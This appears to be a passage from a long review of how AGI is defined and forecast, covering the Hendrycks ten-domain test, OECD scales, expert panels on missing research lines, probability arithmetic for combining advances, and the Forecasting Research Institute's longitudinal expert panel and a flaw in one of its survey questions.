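Another objection is that the scores depend heavily on the grader. *Continual Learning* says that Hendrycks and colleagues give little detail on how they scored each ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that even if the psychological theory, which long predates language model testing, is sound, the later choices about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the result need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their examples are clear enough for anyone to grade a system and publish their own estimate, and they admit that other weights would be reasonable. But they don't report how closely two graders would agree, so a difference of a few points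 between two models may mean little.

The test is also harder than the definition's reference to a well-educated adult suggests. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the test as the real definition. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus, a good ear for music and a place in the top tenth of the population on pattern puzzles. Few graduates could do all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree alone would not be enough. A system could therefore match most educated adults at most things and still fall well short of AGI on this scale.

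Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach since publishing its levels of AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a new list of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that existing tests, including work by Hendrycks, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released a trial version of its AI capability indicators in 2025. More than 50 experts helped develop them over about five years. The indicators cover nine areas: vision, the handling of objects, robotic intelligence, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (which includes thinking about one's own thinking), and a combined area for knowledge, learning and memory. Each area has a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means matching the full human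 ability.

The experts used evidence such as benchmark results to judge which level the best systems had reached, so nobody can reproduce the ratings by running a fixed test. They placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 in every area. The OECD doesn't combine the nine ratings into a total, which avoids the averaging problem. A total would be hard to justify anyway, because the step from level 2 to 3 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5.

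The way abilities are grouped affects which weaknesses are visible. The OECD rates knowledge, learning and memory together, and AI reached level 3 on that scale, helped by its wide knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues score the storage of new memories separately, and GPT-5 got zero. The two results are compatible, but someone who saw only the OECD's rating could easily miss this weakness. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) does list continual learning among the areas where people still outperform AI, and it uses the nine scales to describe its scenarios for 2030.

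### Abilities compared with economic work

Other definitions of general AI are based on the work it could take over. Sarma and colleagues, for example, define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses AGI as shorthand for systems able to automate most cognitive labour. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term for economic replacement, "Replacement AI". The table compares these with the ability-based definitions and with HLMI, the term used in Grace's surveys.

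| Definition | Whom it must match | Share of tasks | Physical work | Cost | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI, by Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Not required | Ignored | Nobody yet; it needs a benchmark |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical person | Cognitive tasks most people do | Not required | Not stated | Teams looking for weaknesses |
| AGI, by Hendrycks and colleagues | Highly proficient educated adult | Everything tested | Excluded | Ignored | Anyone who runs the tests |
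| OECD level 5 | Full human ability | Rated by area, with no total | Included | Ignored | Experts |
| OpenAI's charter | Must outperform "humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI, by Sarma and colleagues | Human level | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AGI, by AISI | Not stated | Most cognitive labour | Not required | Not stated | Not stated |
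| Replacement AI | Must outperform people | Almost all tasks | Included | Cheaper than people | Not stated |
| HLMI | Must outperform human workers | Every task | Included | Cheaper than people | Nobody; respondents imagine it |

Competent AGI and HLMI can arrive on different dates because of cost. A system that can do an accountant's work but costs three times an accountant's salary to run counts towards Competent AGI but not towards HLMI. Physical work can delay HLMI for longer, since a system with full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure might be unable to unload a lorry.

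Economic definitions are closer to what governments care about. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market value, and that legal or ethical concerns may prevent a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. But their own measure tests general education, not the specialised knowledge behind most professions, so they don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

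### Why 57% does not give a date

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

This calculation assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, which is doubtful given the domain scores. Ten of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from mathematics and from reading and writing, where it already has full marks. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 made no gains.

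Pass marks also distort the measured pace of progress. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On a subset of SPACE, people average 88.9%, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%. This large improvement earned no points, but a much smaller one might later complete the requirement.

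In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-domain test, and the journalist Laura Hiscott tried another way of getting from the score to a date. They classified each gap by the kind of advance needed to close it: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the invention of the design behind today's language models.

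Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could close nearly every gap. GPT-5, for instance, invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a factual test, far above the 5% limit for full marks, but Anthropic's models did so much less often. Companies could improve audio by giving it higher priority. The exception was long-term memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott equated with continual learning and expected to need a standard breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

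Looking at each gap separately is a clear improvement on extending a line through two total scores. The 95% threshold also rules out the system with no lasting memory, since even a model with full marks elsewhere would need more than half the points for memory storage. But Khoja and Hiscott don't show how they converted kinds of advance into numbers of years. The dates depend heavily on how soon the breakthrough in memory comes, and there is no trend to extend because both memory scores are zero.

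*Continual Learning* concludes from this that any confident date for AGI is an illusion. That goes a little too far, because a forecaster can still estimate how often the field has produced breakthroughs of a similar size and how many people are working on this one. Such an estimate should leave a lot of room for error, but Khoja's forecast leaves only a 20% chance that the score will not be reached by the end of 2030.

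## Which research lines panels think are still missing, 2025 to 2026

Khoja and Hiscott thought AGI needed only one more breakthrough, in memory. Other experts list more missing pieces, and they disagree about whether companies can supply them by scaling up existing designs with more computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues consider this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. In their summary, people who expect scaling to be enough put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think AGI also needs some targeted new methods put it in the 2030s or 2040s, and those who expect a more radical break with current methods may put it in the 2050s or later.

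### The AAAI panel of March 2025

One of the longest lists comes from the AAAI, the researchers' association that also ran the 2008 panel on the long-term future of AI. In 2024 its president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers to work with her on a study of where the field was going. They included Horvitz and Selman, who had led the earlier panel. The group met online monthly until spring 2025 and once in person. Fifteen more people helped with single chapters, including Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig on the AGI chapter. AAAI (2025) published the study in March, with 17 chapters on topics from reasoning and agents to hardware and geopolitics.

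The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community and got 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the sample leans towards universities rather than the companies that build the largest models. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and just over half were in North America, with most of the rest split between Asia and Europe.

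Many respondents answered only some of the questions. Slightly over 55% of all respondents, about 262 people, answered those on reasoning. The published percentages for the questions on agents are consistent with about 167 answers, roughly a third of the sample.

In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought that scaling existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. If people skipped this topic as often as they skipped the others, the 76% is a share of far fewer than 475 researchers. The article's headline mentions only language models, but the question covered existing AI systems in general.

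The question behind the 76% figure was about one route to AGI and gave no date, so the figure doesn't show that respondents think AGI is far away. A researcher can reject one route and still think AGI could arrive within about a decade. According to Sarma and colleagues, for example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks that systems which predict the next word can never reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of how the world works, any sensory experience and the ability to plan. He wants to replace them with systems that learn abstract descriptions of the world by observing it. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while allowing that it could take much longer.

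The word "scaling" has also become harder to apply since the survey. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024. They are still language models, but companies train them in a new way. People can therefore disagree about whether the 76% were right to expect scaling alone to fall short, depending on whether they credit the progress of 2025 and 2026 to the new training or see these models as more of the current approach.

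According to The Decoder's summary, the panel listed several things AI systems lacked in early 2025, including long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory for past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world.

The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed a very different group from the AAAI panel, mostly experts who think that scaling language models will be enough for AGI, which it defines as AI that could automate most cognitive labour. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* lists eight limitations, which overlap a good deal with the AAAI panel's. It reports that AI systems struggle with long tasks, messy environments and learning on the job, make confident mistakes, and rarely have original scientific insights. Experts on both sides of the argument about scaling therefore see many of the same weaknesses and disagree mostly about what it will take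 to fix them.

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American group that helps set research priorities, held roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other researchers in early 2025. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) presents the ideas as its authors' own, not as those of the people they consulted, so readers cannot count how many participants agreed.

### Agents

Research on agents began long before language models. AAAI's chapter on agents is mostly about getting several of them to work together. Agents that act for different people may have conflicting goals, so since the 1990s researchers have tried to give them social skills such as negotiation. The panel thinks the field has still not fully achieved its original aim of building robust, autonomous systems that can handle complex coordination and long-term reasoning. It also warns that turning language models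 into agents may produce needlessly complicated and expensive systems.

The survey respondents were fairly positive about groups of language model agents. About 69% saw potential for them in collaborative problem-solving, though 60% saw a problem in the mismatch between a model's general knowledge and what a particular system needs. 51.5% think such systems are essential for sustainable AI, and 42.3% disagree that they add unnecessary complexity. AAAI describes this as a debate, but both positions are favourable, so the figures are weak evidence of one. They also don't cover whether AGI requires agents.

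AISI makes that case more directly. Many jobs involve staying on track for days or weeks and correcting mistakes along the way, so a system that can't do this can't automate most cognitive labour. Long tasks are hard partly because small errors accumulate. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

The strongest reply is that ordinary improvement will be enough, and the same arithmetic supports it. If the error rate per step falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the system can complete a 1,000-step task 37% of the time, about as often as it could previously complete a 100-step task. It can then handle tasks ten times as long without a new planning method. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better still.

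For software, the evidence from 2026 strongly favours this reply. At the start of the year, Sarma and colleagues wrote that agents might complete week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration continued, and by the late 2020s if progress returned to its slower long-run trend. In November, METR measured a task time horizon of about a working week, in line with the faster projection.

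Agents have done less well in work that is open-ended or hard to check. AISI cites an experiment in which Anthropic had one of its earlier models run a vending machine, and it failed to make a profit. A more recent test is better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects and had the researchers behind those projects review the resulting papers. Before the experiment, twelve co-authors estimated the chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Seven said 30% or less, four said between 40% and 60%, and one said 95%. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers.

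Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits METR's finding that its staff had no use for the new evaluations that models designed. By late 2026, poor judgment about what was worth doing seemed to limit agents more than the length of a project did. Neither longer tasks nor the research on coordination that AAAI's chapter emphasises will necessarily fix that.

### Continual learning

Panels were asking for continual learning before chatbots became popular. In 2021 a study panel for AI100, a Stanford project that reviews the state of AI every few years, named three capabilities that were making AI more general. One was a single system's ability to keep learning to solve problems from many domains without extensive retraining for each.

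Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought that AGI would be impossible unless models could keep improving from experience after deployment. People learn this way at work, as when a new accountant spends months finding out which clients pay late, which records are unreliable and how the partners like things done. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, numbers that developers set in training and normally don't change afterwards, however long the model works at the firm.

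One reply is that a model doesn't need to change if it can read everything relevant each time. A model's context window is the text it can process at once, and a longer window lets it consult more of its past work. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in August 2025 that models already "learn within the context" and that companies might train them to get better at it. He also suggested updating a model's weights while it works. Khoja and Hiscott, however, think long context gives a false impression of long-term memory and isn't practical over weeks or months.

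Another reply is to give the model an external memory, such as searchable notes. *Real AGI*, a forum post, matches several kinds of human memory to parts of a system built around a language model. The context window serves as working memory. Updates to the weights could supply general knowledge and habits, and searchable text could record particular events, although the post calls existing versions of this a poor implementation. On this view, continual learning may come from several partial solutions that engineers improve separately, rather than from a single breakthrough.

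Notes are better for facts than for skills. The accountant could write down which clients pay late, but she would find it much harder to write down how she can tell that accounts look wrong. A company can teach its model such skills by retraining it on recent work, but the retraining may come months after the experience and may damage old abilities.

In 2026 the OECD still counts continual learning among AI's weaknesses, yet systems now complete software tasks that take a person about a week. If they do this mainly with long contexts and notes, as earlier systems did, a lot of valuable work needs less lasting learning than the argument assumes. But people take much longer than a week to master a job, and METR's tasks are self-contained. A better test would be to leave a system in one job for six months and see whether its work improves.

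### Neuro-symbolic methods

Language models do what AAAI calls "plausible" reasoning. They reproduce patterns that usually lead to good conclusions, but any particular conclusion may be wrong. Formal methods guarantee correct conclusions if the starting facts are correct. The AAAI panel thinks such guarantees matter most where agents act on their own in safety-critical settings, and it sees neuro-symbolic AI as one way to get them. Panel member Kenneth Forbus has long favoured combining approaches. In a chapter for the OECD, Forbus describes deep learning, large databases of linked facts and automated reasoning as three revolutions already under way, and says that a fourth, "integrated intelligence", builds on all three and is just beginning.

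In AAAI's survey, 76.9% of those who answered the questions on reasoning rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, and 61.8% said symbolic techniques would have to make up at least 50% of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning.

The 61.8% deserves some caution. It represents about 162 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey. AAAI also reports that 24.8% put the symbolic share at 75% or more and 38.2% put it at 25% or less. Since no answers fell between 25% and 50%, respondents were probably choosing from options 25 points apart, with 37% choosing exactly 50%. Many may have chosen 50% to say that both kinds of technique matter. The meaning of half-symbolic is also unclear, since measuring the share by lines of code, computing power or steps of reasoning could give very different results.

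The respondents' other answers are in some tension with this one. Only 37.4% thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7% thought it must use a formal system and solver. AAAI itself points out that people find reasoning with guarantees difficult. This makes the panel's argument less relevant to AGI. The need for guarantees is a good reason to use formal methods in a flight controller, but a system could presumably match human reasoning without being more dependable than humans.

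In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus argues for symbols without relying on guarantees. He writes that people keep track of individual people and objects as they change, and that symbols are well suited to this. A database, for example, has a separate record for each customer, so changing one customer's address leaves everything else the same. Marcus was surprised that so little work on neural networks used anything similar. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus argue against the hypothesis that "scaling is all you need", pointing to large models' persistent difficulties with reliable symbolic reasoning. They conclude that neuro-symbolic methods are the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where users need structured knowledge and explanations.

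The strongest reply is that a language model can learn to use symbolic tools. It can write a program to do a calculation or pass a scheduling problem to a solver. These tools already exist, so companies can train models to use them without a new theory of how to combine neural networks and logic.

Whether this reply contradicts the neuro-symbolic view depends on how broad the view is. Belle and Marcus call the approach a "broad church", and a language model with a calculator might well belong to it. Marcus's 2020 paper allows for neural networks that manipulate symbols internally. If a purely neural system learned to do that, both sides could cite it as support for their view.

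### Language models and proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules. During training, it can give a language model reliable feedback on which attempts were right. When the model is solving a new problem, the checker can reject bad proofs until the model finds a good one. Marra and colleagues count such combinations as neuro-symbolic.

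These systems support the claim that neural networks work better with symbolic help. The model might write a convincing proof that contains a mistake, and only the checker can guarantee that a proof is correct. But the model produces the strategy and the intermediate results, and it uses nearly all the computing power. This counts against the stronger claim that half or more of the techniques must be symbolic, at least if the share is measured by computing power.

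In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with systems that relied heavily on formal proofs. In 2025 it reached gold-medal standard with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language rather than for a formal checker. Formal methods were therefore not necessary for finding proofs of that difficulty, but they may still have helped in training, and they remain the better way to make sure that a long proof is correct.

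Mathematics also suits this design unusually well, because its rules define what counts as a proof. No program can check a company's strategy or a scientist's choice of research question in the same way. If AI systems are weakest at tasks whose results are hard to check, as AISI reports, then proof checkers are most useful for tasks that AI systems already handle better.

### What would enable or block AGI by 2040

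The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in waves. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. This question is broader than AAAI's question about scaling because it could cover regulation or a chip shortage as well as missing methods.

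In this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's summary of the wave leaves out the answers on enabling and blocking factors, but its forecasts of AGI's arrival show how optimistic the experts were overall. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

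### How separate advances become one date

AAAI and AISI list missing capabilities without giving each one a probability or combining them into a date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks for a date directly, so its forecast doesn't depend on a stated rule for combining factors either. To turn a list of missing advances into a date, a forecaster has to decide how the advances are related.

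Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 thinks that better agents, continual learning and neuro-symbolic methods each have a 70% chance of succeeding by the end of 2035. If AGI requires all three and they are independent, so that success in one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance of AGI is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If all three succeed or fail together, it is 70%. If any one of them is enough and they are independent, AGI fails to arrive only if all three fail. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so the chance of AGI is about 97%.

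The same assumptions change the median date. The table supposes that each advance, until it succeeds, has the same chance of succeeding every year.

| What AGI needs | Chance by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| All three, independent | 34% | 2038 |
| All three, rising and falling together | 70% | 2032 |
| Any one of three, independent | 97% | 2028 |

The median varies by ten years across the rows, although the forecaster's view of each advance is the same in all of them. AGI arrives with the slowest advance if it needs every one on the list, and with the fastest if any one is enough.

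Real research lines are probably partly correlated, since more money, better chips or help from AI would speed up all of them. Suppose AI research as a whole is equally likely to go well or badly, and each advance has a 90% chance of arriving if it goes well and a 50% chance if it goes badly. The average is still 70%, but the chance of getting all three advances rises from 34% to 43%, which helps if general AI requires every one of them. The chance of getting at least one falls from 97% to 94%, which hurts if any one would be enough.

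A 20% chance of AGI by 2039, roughly the expert panel's figure, could mean that AGI needs three independent advances, each with a 58% chance, or that any one of three independent advances would be enough, each with only a 7% chance. Readers can therefore infer very little from a panel's date for AGI about how hard its members think continual learning is, unless someone also asks them how AGI depends on the different advances.

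These calculations treat each advance as either succeeding or failing, but a much longer context might make up for weak continual learning, and better judgment for some unreliability. The list may also be incomplete. AISI warns that unforeseen bottlenecks may emerge, and any requirement missing from the list makes the chance of having everything in time lower than calculated.

### A forecast made from ten steps

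Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did combine their requirements into a single probability, a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest's judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%. Neither Allyn-Feuer nor Sanders was a typical sceptic. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at a pharmaceutical company, and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in several forecasting competitions, including the 2022 tournament on existential risk.

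The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must also be deployed at scale by 2043. They listed ten events that had to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

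| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
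| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the figures gives the right answer whether or not the steps are related, as long as each figure assumes success in the steps before it, as these do. In the example of three advances that succeed or fail together, the first has a 70% chance. Once it has succeeded, the second and third are certain, so the product is 0.7 × 1 × 1, or 70%.

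Conditional estimates are hard to make, though. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world that already has AGI algorithms, fast learning, cheap computing and good robots, where investors would probably pay for chip factories on a scale that seems absurd today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and their figure for chip production is much higher than it would be without the earlier successes. They also thought these successes would make some later steps harder, because governments would be more likely to regulate AI and rival powers more likely to go to war over it.

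Small amounts of excess caution compound over ten steps. The geometric mean of the probabilities in the table is 58%. If it were 79%, the final probability would be 10%, and if it were 92%, about 45%. Fairly modest differences at each step are therefore enough to produce the judges' whole range. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognise that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to produce a low number, but they think their own figures are fair.

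The cost step lowers the total the most, and it is also one of the least certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start by estimating that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second. They give an 80% chance that AGI will need between one ten-thousandth of that amount and 10,000 times as much. Sarma and colleagues warn that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to another well-known model based on such estimates can move its forecast by decades. The 16% could easily be several times too low or too high.

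Most of the steps are probably necessary for the definition that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. But the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person, so it doesn't require robots or a running cost below $25 an hour. It also doesn't require industry to build enough chips to replace most workers. The first two steps, which concern only software, give a 24% chance by 2043. This is close to the panel's roughly 20% by 2039, even though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is known for its extreme scepticism. The remaining steps are mostly about cost, deployment and politics, so the 0.4% is poor evidence that the missing research will take a long time.

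## A standing panel that answers again and again, 2025 to 2026

Most earlier surveys questioned each person once, so they couldn't show whether individual experts had changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to follow the same people over time. The institute plans to question them about once a month for at least three years. By early July 2026, the panel had answered ten surveys, which the institute calls waves.

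### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the kinds of experts that governments already consult, many of whom don't publish on machine learning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute found the computer scientists mainly through citation counts and highly rated conference papers. It looked for economists who study AI or advise on policy, company staff who had worked on leading models, and researchers at think tanks. Experts could also recommend colleagues.

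Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the public group had already taken part in demanding studies for the institute, so the group is probably more attentive than the public as a whole, even after weighting to match the population.

Panel members agree to take a survey every month. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's full lists, only 280 (7%) completed one. The other 59 experts seem to have come from recommendations and other sources. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, which took 16 minutes and required no further participation, had a response rate of 15%.

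The people who joined also differed from those on the institute's original lists. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of the lists but only 8% of the experts who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to improve the world and whose members often worry about AI, made up 14% of the lists but 28% of the experts who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some answers more weight than others, so that the panel resembled the lists in age, experience, employer and several other respects. This hardly changed the main results. But weighting can't correct the results if the few company employees who joined think differently from colleagues who didn't.

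### How a wave works

Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, usually on one theme, with background information and past data. The first three covered general progress, science, and the spread of AI through society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes wave 4, which was partly about whether AI would speed up its own development. Later waves covered topics such as robotics, the economy, and security.

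In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, regardless of their answers. The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules.

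For quantities such as the share of work hours in which people use AI, each panellist gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance for the middle one and a 75% chance for the high one. The scoring rule encourages honesty by penalising overestimates and underestimates differently. For the low figure, the penalty is 0.75 for each point of overestimation and 0.25 for each point of underestimation. If a panellist raises her honest low figure slightly, her penalty has a 25% chance of rising by 0.75 per point and a 75% chance of falling by 0.25 per point. The expected rise and the expected fall are both about 0.19 per point, so she gains nothing from the change, and a larger one would increase her expected penalty.

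Some questions can't be settled with outside data. When the date for one of these arrives, the institute plans to ask the panel itself what has happened.

Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. The institute awards prizes for the best explanations but keeps its judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges. Some panellists drew opposite conclusions from the same history. One expert thought that AI's record since the release of ChatGPT gave no grounds to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems. The institute doesn't ask panellists to debate such differences in teams, because debate had settled so little in the 2022 tournament.

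### Disagreement between people and doubt within each person

A wide range of forecasts can arise because experts disagree with each other or because each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard result about variance, a measure of how spread out a set of values is:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is the square of that standard deviation, or 25. Their forecasts are each 5 points from the mean of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25. Half of the total variance of 50 therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty, and the other half comes from their disagreement.

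The real panel's results are close to this example. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's figures and combined the curves. Across the first three waves' questions that allowed a range, each expert's own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. Among the public, individual uncertainty made up only 37%.

On these figures, a single expert's full range leaves out about half of the panel's variance. The standard deviation for the whole panel is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. The exact split is uncertain because variance depends heavily on extreme values. The panellists gave no estimates beyond their low and high figures, so those values come from the fitted curves.

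The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four groups of experts and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not consistently more sceptical than people who worked at AI companies. But the groups are small, so the comparisons could easily miss moderate differences.

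### Three scenarios for 2030

In the first wave, panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as reliably as a professional in 2025, for no more than the professional's salary. The descriptions did not cover whether anyone would use AI for the work. The table gives some details.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
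|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few original solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technologies, with human assistants | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
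| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with some help | Do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the same anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Driving | No car that can drive itself everywhere | Taxis that can go anywhere a person can drive | Taxis that are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

In the institute's first report, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The average member of the public gave rapid progress a 26% chance. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% figure as evidence that the experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, had said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

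### A share of votes reported as a probability

But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A share of votes can be very different from a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

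*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. She therefore also gives "rapid" a 20% chance of winning the vote. But the average share of votes she expects it to get is 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%), and the share she thinks most likely is 10%.

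The institute planned to score the answers by their squared error, so 26% would be her best answer. She would be unlikely to work this out during a survey, after reading more than three pages of scenarios. titotal suspects that many panellists simply gave the probability of each scenario, and one superforecaster has admitted doing so. If nearly everyone did, the original report was roughly right by accident. But nobody knows how many did, so the 23% isn't reliable as either a probability or a prediction of the vote.

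The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question, explaining that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but a vote can be counted, so the institute can reward accurate predictions of it. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's leaders, said that even a panellist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what everyone else will choose. Karger also thought the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

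titotal accepts that the rest of the report may well stand, but thinks this question mattered because few others were about AI progress in general. His suggestion is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, then ask separately for predictions about the panel that the institute can score. This would make the survey longer, but it would distinguish someone who thinks rapid progress is a coin toss from someone who thinks the panel will be split whatever happens.

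### How slow is the slow scenario?

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, made a separate objection in a comment on titotal's post. Even the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect AI early, thought a reliable household robot would arrive in mid-2032. Bouchard would give the slow scenario less than a 0.1% chance.

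Panellists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no lower option. They could still predict votes for "slow" as the closest match, so the category covers everything from a complete standstill to fairly capable robots. Murphy and colleagues describe it in their summary as a plateau near current levels, which doesn't fit the robots. The labels may also have influenced the answers. If an ambitious future is called "slow", a panellist who expects ordinary progress may feel she ought to choose "moderate".

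For software, the slow scenario no longer looks ambitious. By February 2026, METR had measured a task time horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, longer than the scenario's eight-hour jobs, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work. Bouchard's objection is much stronger for robots. Each scenario covers both software and robotics, so someone who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics has no scenario that fits well.

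### The AGI question of spring 2026

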